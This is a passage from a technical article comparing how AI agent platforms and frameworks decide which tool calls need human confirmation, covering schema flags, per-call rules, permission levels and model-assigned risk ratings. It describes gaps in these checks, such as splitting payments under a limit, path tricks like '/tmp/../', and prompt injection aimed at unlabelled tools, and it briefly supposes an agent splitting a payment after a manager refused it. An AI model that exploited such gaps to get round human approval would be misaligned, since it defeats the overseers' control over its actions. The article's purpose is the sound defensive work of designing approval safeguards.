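Bedrock makes all three changes without prompting the user. Copilot and Dialogflow prompt before two of them but not before `clearReminders`, and they also prompt unnecessarily for the search. ChatGPT prompts at least once for every operation, so the user can stop the first `clearReminders` call, but it also offers an "always allow" option for that operation.

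To require confirmation for only the three operations that change something, the developer would need to write three labels for Bedrock (`ENABLED` on each) and two for Dialogflow (the two in the list above). ChatGPT and Copilot also need two. The amount of work is similar, but some forgotten labels are harder to notice than others. A tester will see an unnecessary prompt before a search the first time they try the agent, but is much more likely to overlook a missing prompt before a deletion, because the agent simply does what they asked.

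A label for one platform may also count as missing on another. To have `deleteReminder` confirmed on all of them, a developer has to write `x-openai-isConsequential: true` for ChatGPT and Copilot (or rely on their defaults), `x-requireConfirmation: ENABLED` for Bedrock, and possibly an entry in Dialogflow's list. AWS documents only its own field, so if a developer loads a file with only OpenAI's flag into Bedrock, the deletion will presumably run without a prompt.

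In Oracle's Generative AI Agents service, the schema author adds a header parameter named `x-requires-approval` to an operation, and its presence in the schema is enough to require a person's approval. Oracle's *API Endpoint Calling Tool Guidelines for Generative AI Agents* recommends this for POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE operations. That is almost the same test as Google's, but schema authors have to apply it themselves to each operation.

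### Whether to ask or run when unsure

The main argument for prompting is that a missing label carries very little information, because the author may have decided that the operation is harmless or may never have heard of the field. Prompting whenever the label is missing annoys some users, but running the operation without asking will sometimes delete or send something against the user's wishes.

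Even AWS's and Oracle's own samples lack labels. AWS's sample schema for an insurance service includes a POST operation called `sendReminders`, which writes to customers about missing documents. The operation has no confirmation field, so Bedrock would send the messages without user confirmation. Oracle's sample is a POST that creates a storage bucket, and it lacks the header that Oracle recommends for POST operations on the same page. Both companies may have kept their samples short on purpose, but developers copy samples, and operations copied without a label run without confirmation by default.

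Prompting by default also limits the damage from a misspelled label. ChatGPT would still ask before sending a DELETE request, but Bedrock would send it without asking unless schema validation caught the mistake.

AWS offers confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection, which is hard to reconcile with leaving it off by default. Opt-in confirmation protects only the operations the developer already considered dangerous. An attacker who hides instructions in a document can target any operation the agent has, and would do best to choose an unlabelled one.

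One reason to let an agent run without confirmation is the number of calls it makes. AWS's `sendReminders` handles one insurance claim per call, as its description specifies. If an employee asks the agent to chase the missing documents on 40 claims, a prompt for every POST means the employee has to answer 40 questions about something they have already requested. A developer who expects this kind of work might reasonably leave the prompts off, or design one question that covers the whole batch.

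Confirmation prompts also need an application that can show them and someone to answer them. A Bedrock application that isn't built to handle a returned call would get stuck at the first one. When AWS added confirmation in September 2024, developers had been building agents on Bedrock for about ten months, and a default of `ENABLED` could have halted many of those agents. AWS doesn't give this as its reason, but it would explain why confirmation is off by default. Updating the application wouldn't solve the problem for an agent that runs overnight, because nobody is there to answer the prompt.

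AWS says the feature lets developers decide which tools run automatically and which need confirmation first. Leaving that choice to developers makes sense on Bedrock, where the same developer often writes the schema, the code behind it and the dialog, and can take responsibility for all three. In ChatGPT, the API's owner, the builder and the user may all be strangers to one another, so asking for confirmation is the better default.

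Even on Bedrock, though, the argument doesn't require running every unlabelled action without confirmation. Every operation in an OpenAPI schema has a method, so AWS could have asked for confirmation of an unlabelled DELETE and let developers switch that off with one `DISABLED`. Functions have no method, so a client has to ask about all the unlabelled ones or none. Google's method type could solve this if its default were POST instead of GET. A function would then need confirmation until its developer declared that it only reads, which would take one extra line for each harmless function.

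## Approval rules written by the agent's developer

The same tool can be harmless in one deployment and risky in another. Suppose an online shop's API has a `cancelOrder` operation. One developer uses it in an agent that clears out test orders every night, where asking for approval before each cancellation would serve no purpose and nobody would be awake to respond. Another uses it in an agent that talks to customers, which could misread a sentence and cancel an order the customer wanted. The shop publishes only one schema, so the flag must have the same value for both agents.

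The main argument for letting the agent's developer decide which tool calls need approval is that the developer knows who will use the agent, which accounts it can reach and how serious a mistake would be. A rule in the agent's own code can take all of that into account. Several agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, support such rules. The developer's program acts as the client, so it can hold a tool call until someone approves it. The developer either requires approval for every call to a tool or writes a per-call rule, which is code that checks a call's inputs to decide whether the call needs approval.

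Developers can also set approval for tools that somebody else wrote. The framework Agno includes a ready-made set of stock-market tools. In an example from Agno's *User Confirmation*, the developer requires approval for only one of them, which looks up a share's current price. The tool's author would have had little reason to flag it, because the lookup changes nothing. A developer whose data supplier charges for each request might well want to approve each lookup, though Agno doesn't explain its choice.

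### Pausing and resuming in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the setting is called `needsApproval` and is part of the tool's definition. This is an abridged version of a sample from OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*:

```ts
const cancelOrder = tool({
  name: 'cancelOrder',
  parameters: z.object({ orderId: z.number() }),
  needsApproval: true,
  execute: async ({ orderId }) => { /* cancels the order */ },
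});
```

With `true`, every cancellation needs approval. The developer can instead supply a function that receives the inputs and returns true or false. One of OpenAI's samples is a weather tool that needs approval only for San Francisco. If a user asks about Oakland and San Francisco, the Oakland lookup runs while the San Francisco lookup waits for approval. Another sample requires approval for any email with "spam" in its subject line. The test is case-sensitive, so an email with the subject "Spam offer" would go out without approval.

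A call that needs approval goes through five steps:

1. The model calls `cancelOrder` for order 123. Just before running the tool, the SDK evaluates `needsApproval`.
2. If the result is true and nobody has decided on this call yet, the SDK leaves the tool alone and records a pending approval.
3. At the end of the turn, the run pauses. The developer's program receives a list named `interruptions`, with one entry for each pending call. An entry includes the tool's name and inputs.
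4. The program shows the entries to a person, then approves or rejects each one. A rejection can include a message for the model, such as "this order has already shipped".
5. The program passes the updated state of the run back to the SDK, which continues from where it stopped. Approved calls run, and the model receives the rejection text for the others.

The person needn't decide on every call at once. Calls with a decision can go ahead, and the rest pause the run again. When the agent operates a computer screen, a single entry may cover several actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking.

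The SDK's persistent approval, `alwaysApprove`, lasts only for the rest of the run. It applies to the whole tool, so it presumably covers later payments of any size, as "always allow" does in ChatGPT.

A pause can outlast the program that started it, because the developer can save the run's state as text in a database and shut the server down. If the agent makes a request on Friday, a manager can answer it on Monday, and the program then reloads the state and continues. The saved text includes the application's own data for the run, so OpenAI advises against putting secrets in that data. The developer may also change the agent during the pause, so for long waits OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and keeping the old version of the SDK installed alongside the new one. Stored approvals also need protection from tampering, since anyone who can edit one can approve a call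 that no one has reviewed.

This procedure does not guarantee that a person is involved. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, "a person or policy" can decide, and some of the SDK's tools, such as the one that runs shell commands, accept a function that approves or rejects calls immediately. The guide's sample code prints "Approval required" with the tool's name and then approves the call in the next line. The sample is only meant to show the mechanism, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a record of approvals that no person had given.

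### Google's ADK and the manager's answer

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a similar setting, `require_confirmation`, which also takes either `True` or a function. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes the feature as experimental. In Python and Go, the developer can attach a per-call rule to a tool from outside, while in Java and TypeScript the rule has to go inside the tool's own code.

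Some requests need more than yes or no. In Google's example, an employee asks an agent for days off and a manager decides how many to grant. The tool's code, abridged and with a shorter message, looks like this:

```python
def request_time_off(days, tool_context):
    answer = tool_context.tool_confirmation
    if not answer:
        tool_context.request_confirmation(
            hint="How many days do you approve?",
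            payload={"approved_days": 0},
        )
        return {"status": "Manager approval is required."}

    approved = min(answer.payload["approved_days"], days)
    # returns "rejected" for 0, otherwise "ok" and the number
```

The function runs twice. Say the employee asked for five days. On the first run there is no answer yet, so the function requests one. `hint` is the text for the manager, and `payload` gives the form of the expected reply. The manager replaces the 0 with a 3. On the second run, the function takes the smaller of 3 and 5, and the agent can tell the employee that the manager approved three days. If the manager types 7 by mistake, the employee gets five. ADK's sample checks the returned number in the tool itself, whereas in AWS's leave example for return of control on Bedrock, the agent doesn't check the person's changes again.

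Google's TypeScript sample cancels the request if the answer's separate `confirmed` field is false, while the Python sample reads only the number of days. A developer who copies the Python sample should add the missing check, because a refusal could arrive with a nonzero number still in the form.

The developer also has to make sure that the right person answers the confirmation request. In Google's TypeScript sample for expense claims, the agent reports a large payment as "approved by manager" once a confirmation arrives, but the code doesn't check who sent it. The answer can come from a button in ADK's web interface or from another program, which lets a company send the request to a manager by email or chat. If the company leaves the button in the employee's window, the employee can approve their own claims.

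### A payment limit of 1,000

In Google's Python example of a per-call rule, a function for the expense tool returns `amount > 1000`. ADK requests confirmation if the result is true.

| Calls | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of 1,000 | 1,000 > 1,000 is false | Runs without a prompt |
| One payment of 1,001 | 1,001 > 1,000 is true | Prompt |
| Two payments of 600 | 600 > 1,000 is false, twice | Both run without a prompt, for a total of 1,200 |

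In the first row, the developer should have written `>=` if company policy requires approval for payments of 1,000 or more. The third row is a bigger problem, because each call passes the test separately and the rule doesn't add up the amounts. An employee with two genuine receipts would get 1,200 without approval, and so would one who split a single claim to stay under the limit. An agent could also split a payment unprompted, by proposing two smaller ones after a manager has refused a large one.

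A per-call rule can also check only what the inputs contain. In Google's TypeScript sample, the developer instructs the model to drop any currency symbol and pass only the number, so the rule above would require approval for 1,001 yen (a few dollars) but not for 1,000 euros.

To catch the split payment, the rule has to compare the limit with a running total:

- First payment: 0 + 600 = 600, so it runs.
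- Second payment: 600 + 600 = 1,200, so the client prompts.

A rule that enforces a spending ceiling needs a record of earlier payments. The AI SDK, a framework from the cloud company Vercel, gives each rule the conversation's messages, including earlier tool calls. Vercel's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* suggests using these messages to stop at a spending ceiling, to require approval after a certain number of writes, or to refuse a second irreversible action in the same conversation.

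Even a rule that receives the message history can undercount a total. A model can propose several calls in one step, but the rule receives only the messages sent to the model before that step. If the model proposes both payments of 600 together, the rule checks each as 0 + 600. The messages also cover only the current run, so the total restarts at zero when an employee opens a new conversation. A limit per employee or per day therefore needs a database, which the developer's code has to update as soon as it allows a payment. The payment service may be a better place for a firm limit, because it receives the payments from every conversation.

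### Vercel's move from the tool to the agent

In Vercel's AI SDK, a tool that the developer's program can carry out runs as soon as the model calls it, unless a rule prevents this. According to Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, a rule returns one of four statuses:

- `not-applicable`: the tool runs, with no record of an approval. This is the default.
- `approved`: the SDK records an automatic approval and runs the tool.
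- `denied`: the SDK records an automatic denial and gives the model a denied result, with a reason if the developer has supplied one.
- `user-approval`: the SDK asks for approval and waits for the answer.

A consequential flag can require a prompt, but it can't forbid a call as `denied` can. The rule in Vercel's payment example uses `denied` to block the payment without a prompt if the user isn't an administrator. An administrator's payment runs if it is 1,000 or less and needs approval above that. No tool author could write this rule, because it depends on one company's job titles and payment limit.

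The model can retry a call after someone denies it. Vercel suggests adding an instruction that tells the model not to. That only helps if the model complies, but each new attempt still has to pass the approval rule.

Version 6 of the SDK had a `needsApproval` setting on the tool, like OpenAI's. Version 7 deprecates it for ordinary agents and moves the rule to a `toolApproval` setting on the agent or on a single request to the model. The before-and-after example in Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0* is a tool that may delete temporary files freely but needs approval for all others. Abridged and adapted for an agent, it looks like this:

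```ts
// Version 6: the rule belongs to the tool
const deleteFile = tool({
  needsApproval: async ({ path }) => !path.startsWith('/tmp/'),
});

// Version 7: the rule belongs to the agent
const agent = new ToolLoopAgent({
  tools: { deleteFile },
  toolApproval: {
    deleteFile: async ({ path }) =>
      path.startsWith('/tmp/') ? undefined : 'user-approval',
  },
});
```

(`undefined` means the same as `not-applicable`. Both versions have a hole, since the path `/tmp/../home/anna/thesis.doc` begins with `/tmp/` but leads to a file outside that folder.)

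The stated reason for the move is to keep the approval policy close to the agent's configuration and let developers vary it by request. A company that runs one agent for many customers can then give them all the same tool, but let one customer's staff run commands after approval and deny commands to another's staff altogether. The move takes some work, though, because Vercel's automatic upgrade scripts can't fully determine where approval policies should go, according to its release notes for version 7.

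In version 6, the approval rule was attached to the tool, so it applied to every agent that used the tool, an advantage Vercel doesn't mention. If three agents shared `deleteFile`, the team wrote the rule once. In version 7, each agent needs its own `toolApproval` entry, and an agent without one deletes files with no prompt. The team can share the rule as a separate function, but somebody still has to remember to attach it to each agent.

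Contrary to Vercel's advice, OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because checks on an agent as a whole don't run at every point in a workflow with several agents. The advice is about automatic checks, but the reasoning also applies to approval. In OpenAI's SDK, when one agent uses another as a tool, the inner agent's pending approvals appear in the outer agent's list. In Vercel's SDK, the inner agent's tools can't use `toolApproval`.

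Vercel kept `needsApproval` for `WorkflowAgent`, a type of agent for long tasks that saves its progress and can resume hours later, even after a restart. According to Vercel's *WorkflowAgent* documentation, developers can use both settings, and `toolApproval` takes precedence. This combination seems better than either setting alone because a tool's author can set a sensible default that protects every agent using the tool, and an agent's developer can override it.

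### LangChain and Microsoft's Agent Framework

LangChain, another agent framework, puts approval in a component between the model and the tools. The developer gives it a list of tool names and the answers a reviewer may choose for each. The four possible answers are to approve the call, reject it, edit its inputs, or respond in the tool's place. The last is for tools such as `ask_user`, where the person's reply is the result. LangChain warns against using it to refuse a call, because the model will treat the message as a successful result. If a reviewer edits a call heavily, the model may run the tool again.

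A developer can also add a per-call rule in LangChain, which evaluates the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires approval, LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. A fixed test such as `amount > 1000` gives the same result both times, but a rule based on a running total may not. Suppose the limit of 1,000 applies per day, and an employee's second payment of 600 pauses the agent at 11 p.m. The manager rejects it at 9 the next morning. By then the new day's total, including this payment, is only 600, so the rule returns false and the agent pays out the money anyway. The developer can avoid this by storing the first result with the call and having the rule return it the second time.

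The Python version of Microsoft's Agent Framework has an `approval_mode` setting for each tool, which can be `always_require` or `never_require`. In .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, the developer marks a function as requiring approval by wrapping it in a special type. When a function requires approval, the agent returns an approval request instead of its final answer, and the program sends back true or false, according to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*. A comment in the sample code recommends `always_require` for production, even though the sample function only fetches a weather report.

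### Forgotten tools

Under all these schemes, every developer who connects an agent to the hotel's API has to redo the hotel's work, and any of them may forget a tool.

In most of these frameworks, a tool runs without approval if the developer forgets to mark it. LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware* reference describes a tool missing from the developer's list as "auto-approved by default". The same should happen if a colleague later renames `delete_file` to `remove_file` without updating the list, because the entry no longer matches any tool. Agno and Vercel's AI SDK also run unmarked tools automatically. The risk is greatest when an agent loads tools from an outside server at runtime, since the developer can't write a rule for a tool that didn't exist when they wrote the code. Vercel acknowledges that, in this case, "any tool you forgot is silently allowed".

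A developer can also require approval for one tool but overlook another that can do the same thing. An agent may have one tool that publishes code and another that runs any command on the computer. If only the publishing tool needs approval, the model can publish code through the command tool without it. Vercel recommends that the command tool's rule work out what each command would do and apply the same test to that action. The rule should deny any command it can't break down cleanly. This check only covers what the inputs describe, and a tool may do more once it runs. For untrusted code, Vercel recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the code can do.

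The usual reply to the objection is that only the developer knows the deployment, which is true for much of the judgement. The hotel can't know that a travel agency's limit is 1,000, that only the agency's managers may exceed it, or that an agent works in a test account where no booking is real, so a flag from the hotel could not replace rules based on these facts.

But knowing the deployment doesn't help with a tool that the developer never thought about. A better default does, and in most frameworks the developer can write one. In Vercel's AI SDK, for example, a single rule can cover all of an agent's tools and list the harmless ones instead of the risky ones:

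```ts
const harmless = ['listRooms', 'quoteStay'];

toolApproval: ({ toolCall }) =>
  harmless.includes(toolCall.toolName) ? undefined : 'user-approval'
```

With this rule, `bookRoom` needs approval although the developer never mentioned it, and so does any operation the hotel adds later. If the developer forgets a tool, the result is an unnecessary prompt, which someone will notice. Vercel also offers a ready-made version of the rule for tools from outside servers. It requires approval for any tool that the developer's rules don't cover, and a stricter setting denies those tools.

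Strict defaults can block calls the developer meant to allow, and Vercel warns that the first version of a policy "almost always denies things you did not mean to". It suggests a trial period in which the SDK logs what the policy would have decided but lets every call run. The developer reads the log, corrects the policy and then switches it on. During the trial, calls that should have waited for a person's approval go ahead, so a trial with real payments is only sensible if something else limits those payments.

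Starting from the author's labels would reduce the repeated work. A developer who loads the hotel's OpenAPI file could write a rule that reads `x-openai-isConsequential` for each operation and requires approval wherever the flag is `true` or missing. The developer would then write only the exceptions, such as the limit of 1,000 or the test account. The rule would still depend on the hotel's flags being correct, since an operation wrongly marked `false` would run without a prompt unless the developer noticed the mistake.

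## Permission levels chosen by users and administrators

A person who connects email, notebook and hotel tools to the same assistant relies on three tool authors, who may disagree about which actions need confirmation. An agent developer could write code to even out the differences, but most users of a chat assistant can't write code and never see the schemas. The platform handles every call, so it can grade all the actions by one standard. Each user then chooses how much the assistant may do without confirmation.

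With permission levels, the platform decides how risky an action is, and the user decides how much risk to accept. A consequential flag combines these two decisions. Someone who keeps recipes in a notebook app may let the assistant edit them freely, while a law firm using the same app may want a prompt before every change. In a company, an administrator can choose the level for everyone.

ChatGPT lets users and administrators choose permission levels for its apps, which connect it to outside services such as Google Drive and Slack. These levels matter more now that OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, because ChatGPT's use of the consequential flag is ending with them.

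### The four levels in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels, though not every account or app has all of them:

| Level | Reading | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt or refusal |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Prompt | Prompt or refusal |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if low-risk | Runs | Prompt or refusal |
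| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs | Runs unless a safety protection stops it |

The third row is less certain than the others because OpenAI promises only that low-risk actions will run. OpenAI treats exposing sensitive information as a reason for caution, so a user who moves up from "Allow read actions" might start to see prompts before ChatGPT opens a medical file.

A user with a personal account can set a default for all apps and a different level for an individual connected account. For example, the user could set a private Gmail account to "Allow low-risk actions" and keep a club's Gmail account on "Always ask". Choosing "Default" returns an account to the general setting. The general menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", so a user can choose that level only for a single app or account, and only where the app supports it.

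In a managed workspace, which is a company's or school's shared ChatGPT account, administrators can set one permission level for everyone and another for a particular app, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Members may see the resulting prompts but no permission menu. OpenAI doesn't give a complete order of precedence for conflicting settings, but it says that account, workspace, app or connection policies can override "Allow low-risk actions", and that a saved approval can't override a workspace's restrictions.

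The permission level controls only when ChatGPT asks for approval. For ChatGPT to delete a Google Drive file for an employee, an administrator must have enabled the app and its delete action, and the employee's own Google account must have permission to delete the file. If any of these is missing, the deletion fails even with "Allow all actions". Going back to "Always ask" doesn't disconnect the app or withdraw the access Google has granted.

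An app may add actions after an administrator has reviewed it. ChatGPT lets administrators decide in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. It is stricter with custom servers, which an organisation connects itself through the Model Context Protocol. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of such a server's tools and their inputs, and changes take effect only after an administrator has reviewed and published them. The server's operator can't add a new operation to ChatGPT without this review, but can still change the code behind an existing one.

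### What counts as risky

OpenAI gives three grounds on which an action may need extra review: it can affect another service, expose sensitive information, or be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples are:

- contacting people, for instance by email or with an invitation
- any change to a file or record, including its creation or deletion
- new settings for an account, its security or who has access to it
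- purchases and other payments
- passing on private details, such as those about someone's health, money or identity

In the hotel's API, `bookRoom` is a purchase. `cancelBooking` changes a record, and the guest may not be able to reverse it once someone else has taken the room. These grounds don't depend on the HTTP method, so it shouldn't matter that the hotel built cancellation as a GET. `quoteStay` only calculates a price and meets none of these grounds.

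Taken literally, though, OpenAI's grounds for treating an action as higher-risk cover nearly everything. Any change in a connected app affects another service, and people use a notebook or task list mostly to create and edit records. If all of these actions were higher-risk, "Allow low-risk actions" would permit little beyond reading. OpenAI says only that such actions "may" need review, so presumably some count as low-risk. Correcting a typo in a shared document, for example, affects another service but takes a second to undo, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs one ground against another in such a case.

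An earlier set of names was a little clearer. OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, an older version of the administrators' page with a Malay title, lists the levels as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". Under "Important actions", ChatGPT asked on nearly the same three grounds, except that an effect outside ChatGPT had to be "meaningful", which would exclude the typo. The renaming may also have changed what happens to an action that is neither clearly important nor clearly low-risk. The old name suggests that ChatGPT ran such an action without asking, while the new one suggests that it asks first.

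OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) is also inconsistent about write actions in general. One passage says that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before external write actions. Another describes a setting that administrators can choose, under which ChatGPT asks only before important or potentially sensitive actions. An administrator who had read only the first passage could choose the looser setting and still expect a prompt before every external write.

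### The approval card

When ChatGPT needs permission, it shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The buttons vary with the action and the account:

- "Deny" or "Decline" stops the action.
- "Allow" or "Allow once" approves this action only.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves this action and lets later low-risk actions run on the same connected account.
- "Always allow" lets later supported actions run without repeated prompts.

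The last two buttons permit more than "always allow" did in custom GPTs, where it covered one operation. A user who presses "Allow low-risk actions" to get one edit done also allows other kinds of low-risk action on that account.

Some users want narrower permissions than the card's buttons offer. In the forum post *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user who maintains a project backlog in Notion, a note-taking service, complains of having to confirm every update and asks for approvals limited to one action, to selected databases or pages, or to the next 30 minutes. Without these options, such a user has to choose between constant prompts and a much broader permission.

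OpenAI does not offer the "Always allow" option to members of managed workspaces, for connections that are available automatically, or for actions that need additional safety review. In custom GPTs, whoever set the consequential-action flag in the schema used to decide whether users got this option. Now OpenAI decides by its own standard, and it documents no field that a hotel, for example, could use to require a prompt for every booking.

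Some plugins let users buy and sell financial assets from within ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that every such transaction needs a separate confirmation, whatever permission the user has saved. The financial provider controls the confirmation step, so it doesn't have to rely on ChatGPT to establish that the user agreed. OpenAI doesn't say whether an ordinary hotel payment gets the same protection.

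ChatGPT refuses some requests without showing a card, which OpenAI says can happen with "especially risky" actions. A refusal protects a user who would have pressed "Allow" without reading the card, but the user can't overrule it and may not be able to tell it from a fault. In a forum thread, *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a developer reports that the Android app blocked the `delete_zone` tool before the call reached the developer's server, while ChatGPT on the web and on iPhones asked for confirmation and then ran the tool. A reply suggests a fault in the Android app. But OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action on one product surface and ask about it on another, so the block could have been a policy.

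### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk. In February 2026, the company also announced an "Elevated Risk" label for a few features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding assistant, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), one of these features is network access for Codex, which lets it look up documentation on the web. Developers see the label on the settings screen when they turn the feature on. The label applies to the feature as a whole, not to individual calls.

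The Elevated Risk label means that a feature brings risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that the most common is prompt injection. The label differs from a warning about actions that are hard to undo, because a prompt injection can exploit an action that looks harmless, such as a search whose terms include the user's private data.

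OpenAI leaves the choice to users because some of them may be comfortable with the risk. It excludes the labelled features from its standard warranties, so the choice also has contractual consequences. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it judges the protections sufficient, so here too OpenAI sets the grade and can change it.

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced at the same time, switches off or limits features that an attacker could use to extract data, and doesn't depend on anyone's answer to a prompt. For example, it restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts from June 2026.

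### Workspace Agents

ChatGPT's permission levels apply to conversations, not to Workspace Agents, which a company's staff build in ChatGPT and share with colleagues. For these agents, OpenAI leaves the choice to the developer, whom it calls the builder.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent asks before every write by default, but the builder may be able to choose "Never ask" or set approval for individual actions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* suggests requiring permission for sensitive steps such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event. These are everyday tasks, so the sensitive category is large on this view.

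The builder's choice affects other people. An agent can use either the account of whoever runs it or a shared account that belongs to the agent, but in Slack it has to use a shared one. If a builder connects a personal mailbox and chooses "Never ask", a colleague in the Slack channel could make the agent send email in the builder's name, and neither of them would see a prompt. OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual, with only the access the agent needs.

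Builders can also limit the inputs an agent may use. They describe a restriction in plain language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and they review the rule before saving it. For example, a rule can let an agent email only recipients at one domain or read only one document. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that administrators can set similar limits for the whole workspace. These limits resemble per-call rules in an agent framework, except that they forbid some calls instead of sending them to a person for approval.

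This kind of limit makes "Never ask" less dangerous. If the agent can write only to addresses inside the company, an attacker's hidden instruction can't make it use that action to email data to an outsider. But the limits cover only what the agent requests. In OpenAI's example, an agent barred from searching for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing it through another search.

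### Grades that users cannot inspect

The main objection to platform grading is that nobody outside the platform can check it. OpenAI doesn't list the actions it considers low-risk or say whether a fixed list, a set of rules or a model assigns the grades. With custom servers, ChatGPT also considers an action's context, so the same tool may trigger a prompt on one call and not on the next. Users can learn what "low-risk" covers only by trial and error. The consequential flag was easier to predict because OpenAI had published the three rules for it.

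OpenAI also doesn't say whether a tool is more likely to count as low-risk if its author declares it non-destructive. OpenAI's *Define tools* asks plugin authors to declare whether a tool only reads, whether it can do something hard to reverse, and whether it reaches the open internet. OpenAI's submission rules require these labels to be correct, so that the model and users understand whether an action is safe. If the labels do affect which tools count as low-risk, the platform's single standard depends partly on the judgement of many authors.

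OpenAI checks at least some of these declarations. In the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection notice in which OpenAI says that a tool's labels "do not appear to match the tool's behavior" and asks for a justification of each. This is one reported case, but it suggests that reviewers check more than whether the author has filled in the fields. For custom servers, OpenAI leaves the vetting to the organisation that connects them.

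Defenders of central grading can reply that a platform can correct a grade for every tool at once. If OpenAI discovered that hotel cancellations were passing as low-risk, it could change its standard, and users of every hotel app would see the confirmation prompt again without any hotel editing a file. With flags in schemas, each hotel would have to make its own correction, and some never would. Central correction helps most when an attacker finds a harmful use for an action that everyone had thought harmless.

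A central mistake spreads just as fast. When Microsoft changed what `false` means in Copilot, it removed prompts from operations whose authors had not edited their files. A platform also can't correct an error until it notices it, and users who never saw a prompt have little reason to report it missing. Outside researchers and tool authors could find more of these errors if they could see the grades.

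A platform can show users its risk labels while keeping control of them. Unify, which offers an AI assistant for business software, puts visible tags on its tools: "Can change data", "Destructive", "Sensitive data" and "Bulk data". Risky tools need confirmation by default. Users can change this setting for each tool or apply a preset to a whole account, and Unify suggests letting the assistant act freely in a test account but only read data in the real one. Because the tags are visible, a user can notice that a deletion tool lacks the "Destructive" tag before the assistant runs it.

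According to OpenAI, ChatGPT administrators can expand an app's "Read actions" and "Write actions" to see which actions fall under each. "Allow read actions" is therefore the better choice for an organisation that needs to know in advance which actions will run without approval. "Allow low-risk actions" should save staff more approval prompts, but administrators have no comparable list of the actions it covers.

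## Risk ratings a model gives to each call

A hotel's `bookRoom` operation always books a room, so one label can suit every call to it. A command-line tool, which most coding agents have, runs whatever command the model writes. Its schema may need only one input:

```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "description": "Runs a command in the project folder.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "command": { "type": "string" } },
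    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

In one session, an agent might call this invented tool with three commands:

- `ls` lists the files in the project folder.
- `rm -rf build` deletes a folder of files that the computer generated from the source code and can generate again.
- `scp customers.csv backup:` uploads a customer list to another machine.

If a flag on the tool requires confirmation, the user has to approve every listing. Without the flag, the agent can upload the customer list without the user noticing. A per-call rule could distinguish these three commands, but no developer can anticipate every command. Whether a command needs confirmation also depends on the conversation, since the upload is fine if the user asked for a backup to that machine.

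A risk rating is a grade that a model gives to a single call. The reason to use a model is that it can read a command nobody anticipated and compare it with the user's request.

### OpenHands' `security_risk` field

The cheapest way to get a rating is to add an input to the schema and have the agent's own model fill it in. OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, does this with a field named `security_risk`. OpenHands' *Security* describes the process, which comes down to four steps:

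1. OpenHands adds `security_risk` to the tool's schema as a required input.
2. The model proposes a call and fills in the rating along with the other inputs:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_bash",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "rm -rf /tmp/cache",
    "security_risk": "HIGH"
  }
}
```

3. OpenHands extracts the rating and stores it with the proposed action.
4. A confirmation policy compares the rating with a threshold, and OpenHands either runs the command or asks the user.

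The rating needs no second model call, so it adds almost no cost or delay. `LOW` is for actions that only read, `MEDIUM` for changes such as editing a file, and `HIGH` for dangerous operations such as deletion. A fourth value, `UNKNOWN`, means that nothing has rated the action or that its risk is unclear.

Under the `ConfirmRisky` policy, the threshold is `HIGH` unless the developer changes it, and `UNKNOWN` also leads to a prompt. The three commands would probably fare as follows:

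| Command | Likely rating | Threshold `HIGH` | Threshold `MEDIUM` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | `LOW` | Runs | Runs |
| `rm -rf build` | `HIGH` | Prompt | Prompt |
| `scp customers.csv backup:` | `MEDIUM` or `HIGH` | Runs or prompts | Prompt |

An upload from the command line is hard to rate because it resembles both an API call, which OpenHands lists under `MEDIUM`, and a system command, which it lists under `HIGH`. A developer can settle such cases with a written security policy, though the policy is only text that OpenHands inserts into the model's prompt. The sample policy in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* includes an instruction to rate any transmission of data to the outside as `HIGH`.

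The OpenHands documentation is inconsistent on two points. According to one passage, OpenHands adds the field to every tool, but according to another, it adds the field only to tools that can change something. The guide also mentions a separate model for the rating, but on the architecture page the agent's own model fills in the field, and the guide's runnable example sets up no second model. A developer who wants an independent rating would need to check which model produces it.

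### Cline's yes-or-no field

Cline, a coding agent for software developers, asks its model only for a `requires_approval` flag on each command. According to Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, the model sets the flag based on the command and its arguments. Cline has no fixed list of safe commands.

The user's settings determine what the mark does. If automatic approval for commands is off, Cline prompts before every command. "Execute safe commands" lets commands the model marked as safe run without a prompt, and "Execute all commands" lets the rest run without one too. Cline recommends leaving automatic approval off until the user has a specific reason to turn it on, so the mark has no effect on prompts in the recommended setup.

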